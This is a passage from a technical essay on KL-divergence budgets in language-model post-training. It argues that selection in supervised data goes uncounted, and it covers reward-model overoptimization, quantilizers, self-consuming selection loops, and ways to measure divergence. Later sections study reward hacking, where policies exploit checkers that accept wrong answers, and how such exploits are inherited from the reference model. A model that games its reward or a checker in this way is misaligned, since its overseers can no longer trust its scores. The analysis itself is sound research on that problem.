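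Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, both before and after the peak. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two methods by KL, as OpenAI did in its 2022 post. The warning also applies to adding the KL of an uncounted stage of best-of-n fine-tuning to that of a counted stage of PPO, even when the sum uses the right value for their overlap.

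All the initial policies had already had two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on human-written InstructGPT demonstrations. Zero on the KL axis is therefore the supervised model, and the curves don't show how far that model was from GPT-3. The curves are also least reliable near zero, where an uncounted starting distance would matter most. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues think it probably doesn't hold close to that point.

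Some later work supports the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, which use no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold score, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Adjusting for response length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization.

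An invented example shows how the choice of rule affects the remaining budget. Suppose the true reward peaks 9 nats from the pretrained model, and 1 nat of selection by the same proxy went uncounted. Under repeated reweighting, (√9 − √1)² = 4 nats remain. Under repeated best-of-n, about 7.2 nats remain. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model.

If the developer in this example ignored the uncounted nat and allowed 9 nats from the reference, the policy would end up 16 nats from the pretrained model under reweighting and 10.8 under best-of-n. By Gao and colleagues' formulas for the two methods, the true gain would be about 5% below its peak under reweighting and about 1% below under best-of-n. The curves are fairly flat near the peak, so a small overshoot loses little of the gain. The example also assumes that the peak stays at a fixed distance from the pretrained model. If the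 developer trained the proxy on the reference model's own samples, the peak may instead depend on the distance from the reference.

Gao and colleagues used the square-root rule themselves to analyse repeated RLHF, in which the developer trains a new reward model before each round. They assumed that d adds across rounds and that α and β stay constant. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the predicted gold score is

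$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

so retraining the reward model raises the final score by βd log k. Under this assumption, four rounds that each report 1 nat from their own starting point leave the policy 16 nats from the first one.

The evidence for adding square roots comes from PPO runs without a KL penalty, where the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If successive steps had moved the policy in unrelated directions, the divergence would have grown roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This suggests that the policy moved steadily in one direction, but each run used a single reward model throughout. Gao and colleagues left testing the assumption across separate rounds to later research, and expected the formula to fail when the distance per round becomes very small.

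### Many rounds of selection

For repeated best-of-n, each round multiplies the effective number of draws. Six rounds at Llama 3's typical 10 to 30 draws per prompt would be equivalent to best-of-n with n between 1 million and 729 million:

| | 10 draws per round | 30 draws per round |
|---|---|---|
| Each round from its own source (nats) | 1.40 | 2.43 |
| Sum over six rounds (nats) | 8.4 | 14.6 |
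| Total from the first model (nats) | 12.8 | 19.4 |

The totals are upper bounds that assume perfect imitation. They hold even if the reward model changes between rounds, because six rounds of selection are equivalent to picking one response from at most n⁶ independent draws, and no selection rule can exceed the value the best-of-n formula gives for that many draws.

Several features of real training keep the selection component well below the ceiling. Developers usually retrain the reward model between rounds, so a later round may stop favouring, or even penalize, responses that an earlier one selected by mistake. They also mix in human-written examples and answers from older models, which dilute the latest selection. If each round restarts from the pretrained model, as it apparently did for Llama 2, the new student can pick up the earlier selection only by imitation, and plain fine-tuning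 often captures little of what best-of-n achieves. The selection component also cannot reach the ceiling on prompts with few likely answers.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if selection and imitation continue indefinitely. In each round, a model produces K samples, a user picks one, and the next model learns from the picked samples. The probability that the user picks a sample is proportional to the exponential of its reward, as in soft best-of-n.

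If the next model fits the picked samples perfectly and the reward has an upper limit that the first model can approach, the average of the exponentiated reward never falls. In each round it rises by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where r* is that limit. Progress continues as long as rewards vary, and the variance shrinks to zero. If the first model gives the highest-reward responses a total probability s greater than zero, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those responses. The limiting distribution is log(1/s) nats from the first model. If the best responses make up 1 in 1,000 of its output, for example, the figure is 6.9 nats, however many rounds take place.

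The number of candidates, K, determines which rule describes the loop. With finite K, one round makes a response at most K times as likely. As K grows without limit, each round multiplies the probabilities by the exponential of the reward, as KL-regularized reinforcement learning does. Ferbach and colleagues note that t rounds then give the same distribution as RLHF with a KL coefficient β of 1/t. Pure imitation of the chosen samples can therefore follow the square-root rule if rewards are normally distributed and the user chooses from very many candidates.

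Mixing in samples from the first model at every round can limit the drift permanently. Let λ be the ratio of picked samples to first-model samples in the training data. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), Ferbach and colleagues prove that in every round

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|p_0)\le-\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)$$

where p₀ is the first model and p_t the model after t rounds. The condition means that picked samples make up less than 1/K of the data. With K = 4 and 10% picked samples, the model never moves more than 0.41 nats from where it started. Supervised datasets usually contain a much larger share of selected responses, and then the theorem gives no limit.

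Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the class shares still grew more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When the training data contained two real images for every kept one, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

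Real data may not help as much against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the experiment with malicious picks and found that a limited amount of real data did not prevent the damage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets the users' preferences change along with the model, which adds the risk that the preferences themselves drift. Repeatedly retraining a reward model on the latest policy's outputs could cause similar drift.

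Ferbach and colleagues focused mainly on web data. One of their examples, JourneyDB, consists of images that users of the Midjourney image generator chose to enlarge, usually from four options. If web text has been selected in a similar way, a language model pretrained on it reflects some of that selection, and even a count that starts from the pretrained model will leave it out.

### Maximum density ratios combine more simply

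For a given response, the density ratio of P to B is the ratio of P to S times the ratio of S to B, so the maximum density ratio for the whole process is at most the product of the maxima for its stages. With D∞ as the logarithm of the maximum ratio,

$$D_\infty(P\|B)\le D_\infty(P\|S)+D_\infty(S\|B)$$

Take the logarithm of the most that a stage of selection multiplies any response's probability. This measure obeys a triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not. A developer can therefore add the logarithms for successive stages to get an upper bound on the logarithm for all of them combined, even if the stages used different scores. For example, best-of-ten followed by best-of-ten makes no response more than 100 times as likely.

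A maximum ratio also limits expected harm. If every response has a harm score of zero or more, and no response is more than M times as likely under P as under B, then the average harm score under P is at most M times the average under B. Suppose the pretrained model produces a particular harmful response once in a million tries, the reference keeps only the top tenth of responses, and later selection is best-of-100. The final policy then produces that response at most 10 × 100 times as often, or once in 1,000 tries. Applying only the later stage's factor of 100 to the pretrained model's rate would wrongly give a limit of once in 10,000.

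Jessica Taylor used this guarantee for the quantilizer, her proposal for a safer optimizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the expected cost of a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times. Threshold filtering on a score is quantilization of the pretrained model's output, and best-of-n has the same guarantee as picking from the top 1/n.

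*When to use quantilization* cites Taylor's proof that, for a given limit on the maximum ratio, quantilizing achieves the highest proxy score. But the guarantee depends on harms having no compensating benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the true reward into the proxy and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −k under the base distribution, its average under a quantilizer is at least −k/q. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee, because selection could upset a balance between large hidden gains and losses in the base.

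Carey also tested quantilization in three simulated games by training networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, much as developers fine-tune on selected responses. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximized the proxy. They clearly beat networks that imitated all the demonstrations in only one game, and only when imitating the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than those networks in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee covers the ideal selected distribution, which a trained network only approximates.

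The maximum ratio in KL-regularized reinforcement learning can be large or even infinite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes the worst case. If the distribution of proxy rewards has a heavy upper tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward under any limit on KL divergence, however small, by putting a little probability on responses with enormous scores. Penalizing a Rényi divergence of order above 1 prevents this under somewhat milder assumptions about the tail than a KL penalty needs, because it penalizes large density ratios more heavily. A cap on the maximum ratio also prevents it, provided the average reward under the pretrained model is finite.

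The drawback of this simplicity is that one response can determine the maximum. A supervised student that imitates best-of-ten almost perfectly but repeats one memorized sentence may have a maximum ratio in the billions. The ratios also multiply across separate decisions. An agent that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of six steps can make a particular sequence a million times as likely, which is one reason quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games, a weakness that MIRI acknowledges. The guarantee also depends on how safe the model at the start of the chain is. If a pretrained model often writes harmful text and supervised fine-tuning has made it much safer, a limit measured from the reference is more informative about the final policy's harm than one measured from the pretrained model.

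## How far supervised models have moved from pretraining

The rules for combining training stages require the size of the first stage, KL(S‖B), where S is the supervised reference model and B is the pretrained model. The best-of-n limit covers only responses sampled from B, but much supervised data comes from other sources.

### Human-written demonstrations

Let W be the distribution of answers that hired writers produce, and D the distribution of the demonstrations that the developer keeps. The identity for three models from the previous section gives

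$$\mathrm{KL}(D\|B)=\mathrm{KL}(D\|W)+\mathrm{KL}(W\|B)+\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\frac{W}{B}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{W}\Big[\log\frac{W}{B}\Big]\Big)$$

The first term measures selection among the writers' texts. The usual formulas apply to it, with the writers in place of the model, so keeping the best tenth of submitted answers gives 2.30 nats. The second term measures how differently the writers and the model write, and the number of candidates does not limit it. The first two terms do not necessarily add up to the total, because of the overlap in brackets.

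For example, suppose the writers give short answers half the time and long ones half the time. The pretrained model gives short answers of this kind 1% of the time and long ones 0.01% of the time, and otherwise writes something else. Within each kind, the writers and the model agree on the relative probabilities. The writers' distribution is then 6.21 nats from the model's. Keeping only the short answers or only the long ones is 0.69 nats of selection in either case, but keeping the short ones reduces the total distance to 4.61 nats, while keeping the long ones increases it to 9.21.

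The size of the selection term also depends on whose writing W describes. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose InstructGPT's contractors. The test's effect is part of the first term if W covers everyone who applied, and part of the second if W covers only the people they hired.

A different split has no overlap. Suppose every demonstration passes some test that the pretrained model passes with probability c, and let p₊ be the distribution of the model's own passing responses. Then

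$$\mathrm{KL}(D\|B)=\log\frac1c+\mathrm{KL}(D\|p_+)$$

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) derive this in *RL's Razor* while proving that p₊ is the closest distribution to the model among all those that always pass. Any demonstrator that always passes is therefore at least log(1/c) nats from the model, which is 3.0 nats for a pass rate of 5%. If the demonstrations are 100 nats away, the other 97 come from differences between the writers' passing answers and the model's own. Some of those differences may still come from selection on other grounds, such as a grader's taste.

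Nobody can compute the writers' probabilities, but a developer can bound KL(D‖B) using training losses. As with filtered samples, a model's average loss on the demonstrations is their entropy plus their divergence from the model. Entropy is never negative, so KL(D‖B) is at most the pretrained model's loss. During fine-tuning, the loss on held-out demonstrations falls by KL(D‖B) − KL(D‖S), so KL(D‖B) is at least as large as that fall. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.6 nats per token and the demonstrations average 200 tokens, KL(D‖B) is between 80 and 400 nats.

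*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the upper limit for single tokens. It measures how much the model must adapt to a token by the token's negative log-probability before fine-tuning, because this equals the divergence of a model that always produces that token. This measure is right for a student that memorizes its demonstrations but too high for one that learns the writers' full distribution, because it includes the variety in how people write.

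A model's own uncertainty cannot narrow the range. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) predicts that a model trained to convergence has an entropy equal to its loss, when both are measured on its training data. Experiments confirmed this after pretraining and after SFT. The equality also held for pretrained models on fine-tuning data they had not yet seen, which the theory does not guarantee. So a pretrained model's entropy can equal its loss while the model is still far from the writers, and the distance is then the amount by which its entropy exceeds theirs. The paper concludes that pretrained models tend to give some probability to text outside the data distribution, rather than being overconfident about likely tokens. Part of what SFT does may therefore be to remove continuations that no writer would produce, which is neither a change in format nor selection by a proxy.

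### Measuring the divergence directly

The uncounted divergence is an average over the reference model's responses, not the writers'. To measure it, a researcher samples responses from S, calculates each one's log-probability under both models, and averages the differences:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(S\|B)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{S(y_m\mid x_m)}{B(y_m\mid x_m)},\qquad y_m\sim S(\cdot\mid x_m)$$

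This requires token probabilities from both models, so outsiders can do it only if the developer has released the pretrained model as well.

The estimate is correct on average, but *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that it varies widely and can be negative, which a true divergence never is. Suppose the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 20 nats across responses. With 100 responses, the standard error is 2 nats, more than the 1.40 nats of a best-of-ten selection. Reducing it to 0.1 nats would take 40,000 responses.

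A popular correction, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds B(y)/S(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. This makes every estimate non-negative, but a response that is far more likely under B than under S can dominate the average, and the variance can be unbounded. Amini and colleagues instead calculate the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response, and add these up. Their estimator is also correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple one. It was the most stable of the methods they compared on a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning towards positive film reviews.

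The prompt format causes a different difficulty, because chat models expect special markers around each turn that a pretrained model may never have seen. If B gives the marker that ends a response a probability of one in a million, that token alone adds 13.8 nats to every response. A researcher can leave the marker out and give B the question as plain text, but B may still not answer it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, made answers more likely with a template that has headings for the question and the answer, and improved them further with worked examples. Each choice gives a different starting distribution, and so a different divergence.

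A per-token average also depends on which tokens it includes. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) compares models with versions of themselves compressed to lower numerical precision. It measures divergence only on response tokens, because including the prompt would dilute the result. If a 100-token response averages 0.4 nats per token and follows a 300-token prompt with no divergence, the average over all 400 tokens is 0.1.

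The per-token divergences add up to KL(S‖B) only when the responses are sampled from S. Researchers sometimes use fixed reference answers instead, which shows how the models differ on texts that S may rarely generate. The prompts also affect the divergence, because memorized answers can raise it on fine-tuning prompts and questions with one obvious answer can lower it.

### What researchers have measured

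In an early comparison, Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token, and looked up how the pretrained Llama 2 ranked each token in the same context. The pretrained model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The share outside the top three was similarly low for Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had SFT but no reinforcement learning. The tokens that changed most were stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety disclaimers, while the pretrained model already ranked most names and facts first.

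The difference was greatest early in the response. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the pretrained model could write the rest of an answer fluently. Lin and colleagues took these results as support for the hypothesis that such training mostly teaches a style of response and adds little knowledge.

Even so, a small share of changed tokens can add up to many nats of divergence. A token that the pretrained model ranks second or third has a probability of at most 1/2, and one outside its top three has at most 1/4. With these average shares, a 200-token answer has 29 tokens that rank second or third and about 16 outside the top three, so its negative log-probability under the pretrained model is at least 42 nats. A chat model that always takes its most probable token gives this answer every time, so its divergence on that prompt is at least 42 nats. At temperature 1 the divergence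 could be much lower, since two models can rank tokens differently while giving them similar probabilities.

Stylistic changes can also result from selection. Lin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT and similar models often answer in lists because human feedback trained their reward models to favour lists. If so, the first token of a list reflects selection by the proxy, even though it carries no knowledge.

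Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct results and had no KL penalty. For the mathematics fine-tuning data, they sampled up to 16 responses per question from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one with the right final answer, which gave them responses for 96% of the questions. For chemistry they did the same with GPT-4o.

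At the same accuracy on the new task, the supervised models were farther from the starting model and had lost more of its other abilities. Lambert reports an R² of 0.96 for the link between divergence and forgetting, but that figure comes from a small image classifier the researchers built to test the idea. For the language models, R² was 0.71. The researchers measured divergence on prompts from the new task as KL(π₀‖π), the opposite direction from an RLHF penalty. In the image experiment, the direction RLHF uses predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

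For the chemistry questions, they also sampled answers from the model as it trained and updated it only on the correct ones, which is threshold filtering with constantly refreshed samples. This reached the same accuracy as SFT on GPT-4o's answers with a significantly smaller divergence. Both methods trained only on correct answers, so the difference came from who wrote them. Giving the model wrong answers to avoid, written by an outside model, did not lower the divergence as far. A reference model trained on its own filtered samples has probably moved much less from pretraining than one trained on answers from people or another model.

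Even with the same data, the distance depends on the training method. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compared three ways of training on question and answer pairs. A method that weights examples by how well the model already knows the answer stayed closer to the starting model than ordinary SFT did, while a method that moves probability between particular tokens moved farther away. In the medical experiments of *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, weighting each token by its current probability caused severe drift from the starting model. Adding a KL term to the same loss kept the drift small.

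Wang and colleagues tracked the same probability-weighted method on LLaMA-2-7B, using 10,000 medical questions. The correlation between the old and new probabilities of the correct tokens soon fell to about 0.8, and the average absolute difference rose to about 0.18. Most of this change came early in training. Ordinary SFT changed the probabilities less.

Other researchers have measured only particular tokens. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares pretrained and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B on the first token of the answer. It keeps only the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens and rescales both models' probabilities, so that irrelevant words do not distort the comparison. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and averages the divergence separately over supported and unsupported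 factual claims. It measures each direction of the KL divergence on responses from the matching model, as the definition requires.

| Source | Models compared | Text | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Pretrained and chat models | Chat model's most probable responses to 1,000 prompts | Token ranks, and KL at each position |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | An instruction-tuned model and further-trained versions | Prompts from the new task | KL of the starting model from the trained one |
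| *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* | Starting and fine-tuned models | Question and answer pairs | KL per token, starting model first |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B before and during fine-tuning | 64 held-out medical examples | Change in token probabilities |
| *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* | Pretrained and fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B | First token of the answer | KL over ten rescaled tokens |
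| *Features as Rewards* | A base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning | Each model's own responses | KL per token within factual claims, both directions |

None of these measures gives the divergence of an SFT model from its pretrained model in nats per response, and most cannot be converted to it. Suppose a fine-tuned model puts nearly all its probability on ten first tokens, to which the pretrained model gives 1% in total. Rescaling the pretrained model's probabilities to sum to 1 over those ten tokens hides ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of divergence, which is the part that comes from learning to answer in the expected form. Multiplying a per-token average by response length gives the divergence per response only if the average measures KL(S‖B) and covers every token of responses sampled from S.

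### A minimum from win rates

Comparing the two models' responses is less informative than comparing their probabilities, but it is easier and can still set a minimum on the divergence. Best-of-n beats a single draw with probability n/(n + 1), so a model with a win rate of w has an equivalent n of w/(1 − w). If a reward model scores the SFT model's response higher than the pretrained model's 80% of the time, the equivalent n is 4, for which the usual formula gives 0.64 nats. The true minimum is slightly lower, 0.62 nats, because Gui and colleagues' optimal policy reaches the same win rate with less divergence than best-of-four.

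This is a minimum for the whole distance between the two models. For it to be a minimum for the selection component, a prompt must give the pretrained model the same format, style and task as the SFT model. If the prompt does this perfectly, only selection by the proxy can explain the wins.

The figure is still a minimum when the win rate is averaged over prompts. The least divergence needed for a win rate is a convex function of that rate (its graph curves upwards), so the average of the minimums for individual prompts is at least as high as the minimum for the average win rate. If the SFT model wins 65% of the time on half the prompts and 95% on the rest, the average is still 80%, but the average divergence must be at least 1.07 nats. If it wins 80% on half and 20% on the rest, the average is 50%, the same as if the model had not changed, but the divergence is at least 0.62 nats on every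 prompt.

Gui and colleagues count a tie as a win, which makes no difference for continuous scores. But with a pass-or-fail test that both models pass 90% of the time, this rule gives a win rate of 91% and an equivalent n of about 10, even if the models are identical. Counting each tie as half a win gives 50%, as it should for identical models.

Sampling error can also affect the estimate. An 80% win rate from 500 independent comparisons has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. Under the best-of-n formula, that interval corresponds to a divergence of about 0.49 to 0.82 nats.

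A much larger error comes from comparing the SFT model with a pretrained model that has no suitable prompt. In the earlier example, the pretrained model answers directly once in a thousand tries, and SFT makes it answer every time, with no preference among the answers. If the reward model ranks every answer above any text that isn't an answer, the SFT model wins 99.95% of the time. The equivalent n is 1,999, or 6.6 nats. The actual divergence is 6.9 nats, so 6.6 is a correct minimum, but none of the divergence comes from selecting better answers.

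Lin and colleagues showed how much a prompt can change such a comparison. They tested the pretrained models with a plain template, with ordinary examples, and with URIAL, a fixed prompt that combines a general instruction with a few examples in a careful, engaging style. GPT-4 scored responses to 800 ordinary prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT scored responses to 200 harmful prompts for safety, all on a scale of 1 to 5.

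| Model | Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 2 7B | Plain template | 2.90 |
| Pretrained Llama 2 7B | Fixed examples in a plain style | 3.18 |
| Pretrained Llama 2 7B | Examples chosen to resemble each question | 3.72 |
| Pretrained Llama 2 7B | URIAL, three examples | 4.33 |
| Vicuna 7B (SFT) | Its recommended prompt | 4.46 |
| Pretrained Mistral 7B | URIAL, three examples | 4.63 |
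| Mistral-7B-Instruct (SFT) | Its recommended prompt | 4.44 |

Prompting Llama 2 with three examples and an instruction closed 92% of the gap between its score with the plain template and Vicuna's score. The prompted Mistral model scored higher than its SFT version. A win rate against a pretrained model with the plain template would therefore mostly measure what a short prompt can achieve without training.

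But URIAL is not a neutral baseline. Lin and colleagues wrote its examples in the style of chat assistants, partly because people find that style appealing. A pretrained model that imitates them benefits from some of the same selection a developer wants to measure, so the comparison can understate the selection component. Examples picked at random from unselected answers would teach the format with less of this problem, so they may be better for measuring selection even if URIAL's examples produce better answers.

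### Where pretraining ends

All these distances are measured from a pretrained model, but pretraining can itself include selection. Developers filter web text with classifiers that score its quality, and they increasingly add synthetic text and examples of instructions with answers. A quality classifier is also a proxy. If a developer keeps the top tenth of documents by its score, the filtered collection is 2.30 nats per document from the original. That figure is a poor guide to how filtering changes the model's response to a given prompt, because the filter may remove most of some kinds of text and little of others.

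This sort of selection can also go too far. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao found that aggressively filtering web text could make a GPT-like model worse on many tasks. He suggested that selecting strongly for a proxy of quality had harmed the quality itself, which is overoptimization that occurs before any fine-tuning.

Changes in pretraining data can also make the uncounted divergence look smaller without reducing the total amount of training towards a goal. Suppose a developer adds enough question-and-answer text to raise the pretrained model's rate of direct answers from one in a thousand to one in ten. Teaching it to answer every time then takes 2.3 nats instead of 6.9. If raters like the added answers, the pretrained model's scores also rise, so the SFT model wins fewer comparisons with it and the equivalent n falls. Two reference models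 of different generations can therefore have the same divergence from their pretrained models after very different amounts of selection.

Researchers who need a clean starting point sometimes choose an older model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* used LLaMA-2-7B for its medical experiments to avoid possible "contamination from prior supervised knowledge". Wang and colleagues used the same model to test the effect of a small amount of contamination. Their method weights each training token based on its probability under a fixed earlier model. When they first fine-tuned that earlier model on 2,000 medical examples, the token weights became substantially less useful, and further fine-tuning made them worse. Fine-tuning the earlier model with ordinary SFT did less damage than fine-tuning it with the probability-weighted method.

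Model names are little help in working out where a divergence is measured from. Wang and colleagues use "pretrained" to mean whatever model existed before their own supervised stage. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models as its "base" checkpoints and treats their weights as the pretrained ones. The "base" model in Shenfeld and colleagues' language experiments was also instruction-tuned. A divergence measured from such a model leaves out all its earlier post-training, including any selection by a reward model, even if the paper calls it the distance from the base model.

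## Whether the uncounted part matters

The case for worrying about uncounted optimization has four premises. The score used to select the supervised data shares errors with the score that reinforcement learning later maximizes. A KL budget measured from the reference model does not count the earlier selection. That selection is large enough to matter, and it makes the final model worse. Each premise is plausible but faces a serious objection, and experiments have tested only parts of the argument.

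### Shared errors

Errors carry over from one stage to the next only if both proxies overrate the same responses, and there are good reasons to expect them to overrate different ones. Different people may judge the demonstrations and the later comparisons, and developers often retrain their reward models. Coste and colleagues put the usual agreement between human annotators at only 60–75%, so many errors must be specific to one annotator on one occasion.

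A simple model shows how much the overlap matters. Let X be a response's true quality, P₁ the score that selects the supervised data and P₂ the score that reinforcement learning maximizes. Each score is the true quality plus an error:

$$P_1=X+Z_1,\qquad P_2=X+Z_2$$

Suppose that X, Z₁ and Z₂ are jointly normal across the pretrained model's responses to a prompt, and that the errors are independent of quality. Gao and colleagues used a version with one proxy to show how selection divides between quality and noise. With two proxies, if the earlier selection raises the average of P₁ by m standard deviations, the later proxy's average error rises by

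$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[Z_2]=m\cdot\mathrm{corr}(P_1,Z_2)\cdot\mathrm{sd}(Z_2)$$

The correlation between the first score and the second proxy's error therefore determines how much error carries over. The formula holds for best-of-n, threshold filtering and exponential reweighting, as long as the selection depends only on P₁ and the fine-tuned model perfectly imitates the resulting distribution.

For example, let X, Z₁ and Z₂ all have a standard deviation of 1, so that error accounts for half the variance of each score. Best-of-ten raises P₁ by 1.54 of its standard deviations, with these effects:

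| Correlation between the two errors | Correlation between P₁ and Z₂ | Rise in true quality | Rise in the later proxy's error | Error's share of the rise in P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.09 | 0.54 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 50% |

If the two proxies' errors are unrelated, as with independent raters, none of the first proxy's mistakes carry over. But the earlier selection still makes the later proxy less useful, because it leaves less variation in quality. After best-of-ten, the variance of X falls to about 0.67 while the variance of Z₂ stays at 1, so only about 40% of any further rise in P₂ is real improvement, compared with 50% before the selection.

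The errors of real reward models probably correlate to some extent, because the models are trained on labels from similar people. For InstructGPT, the same contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. Gao and colleagues point out that labelers sometimes choose options that only appear to match what they want. A reward model that predicted such labels perfectly would reproduce the mistake, and so would a second reward model trained on other labels from the same people.

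Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical comparisons, with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, and varied only the random seed. Best-of-n selection by the average of the five scores still led to overoptimization, perhaps because all five models made the same error, or because one overrated a response enough to dominate the average. Selection by the lowest score showed no overoptimization, even at 12,500 draws. The lowest score protects against overoptimization only when at least one model does not overrate the response, so even models trained on the same labels did not make identical mistakes.

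The correlation in a real pipeline is unknown, and it probably varies with the kind of error. A bias toward long answers could easily affect every rater and reward model a company uses, while a reward model's error in scoring one phrase may disappear when the developer retrains the model.

### Budgets tuned on the reference

Developers usually choose a KL budget by trying several, evaluating the resulting models and keeping the best. They rarely derive it from theory. If people judged policies trained from the current reference, their judgments already reflect the effects of any earlier selection. A developer who finds that a budget of 4 nats works best with that reference doesn't need to know how the reference was produced.

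This defence works only while the reference stays the same. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two SFT models with DPO, using the same preference data and recipe, and varied the penalty strength β. The models were a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 7B, a fine-tuned Llama 2. GPT-4 compared their answers with its own, and the table gives the scores, adjusted for answer length.

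| β | Mistral SFT model | Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

At β = 0.01, the Mistral model had its best score, while Tülu 2 scored lower than before DPO. The developers of both models originally used 0.1, which was too strong a penalty for either. A penalty tuned on one reference can therefore be harmful with another. But the two models were built from different pretrained models and used different supervised data, so the experiment does not show that earlier selection caused the difference.

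Budgets may sometimes transfer between models, since Gao and colleagues' two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But both policies went through the same supervised stage, so their data contained the same amount of uncounted selection. The risk is greatest when a developer improves the supervised data and keeps the old budget. In the earlier invented example, 1 nat of selection reduced a 9-nat budget to 4 nats under the square-root rule. If the next reference model has 2 nats of selection, only about 2.5 nats remain.

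*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected the choice of reference model. According to *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), replacing the reference after every round changes the objective, because the penalty then limits only how far the model moves within each round. A developer who fine-tunes on selected samples and then measures movement from the resulting model has replaced the reference once.

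A limit measured from the reference also doesn't prevent exploits that the reference already produces. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves this for a checker that accepts all right answers and some wrong ones. Ideal KL-regularized training multiplies the probabilities of two equally scored responses by the same factor, so it preserves their ratio in the reference. For any given prompt, the share of exploits among accepted answers therefore stays the same at every penalty strength. If imitating a careless teacher has raised that share from 1% to 10%, reinforcement learning with the checker leaves it at 10%, and the counted divergence does not include the earlier increase.

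Inherited exploits can look like a product of reinforcement learning. In the earlier equal mix of easy and hard prompts, with pass rates of 90% and 5%, suppose exploits make up 1% of the accepted answers to easy prompts and 40% of those to hard ones. Before reinforcement learning, about 3% of all accepted answers are exploits, because few accepted answers come from hard prompts. Once nearly every answer passes, the overall share rises to about 20.5%, even though the share within each kind of prompt has not changed. *Wrong the Same Way* gives the general formula for this effect. Real training can also change the share for individual prompts, because what a model learns on one prompt affects its answers to others.

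Some developers train without a KL penalty, so they have no KL budget to misjudge. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training reasoning models, omits the penalty because such models can move far from their starting point anyway. Its reward comes from checking the final answer, not from a learned reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also dropped the penalty for rule-based tasks, but warns that doing so with a reward model or a language model as judge risks reward hacking. For runs without a penalty, the uncounted optimization matters only if a more heavily selected starting point changes the outcome.

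### A few nats against a hundred

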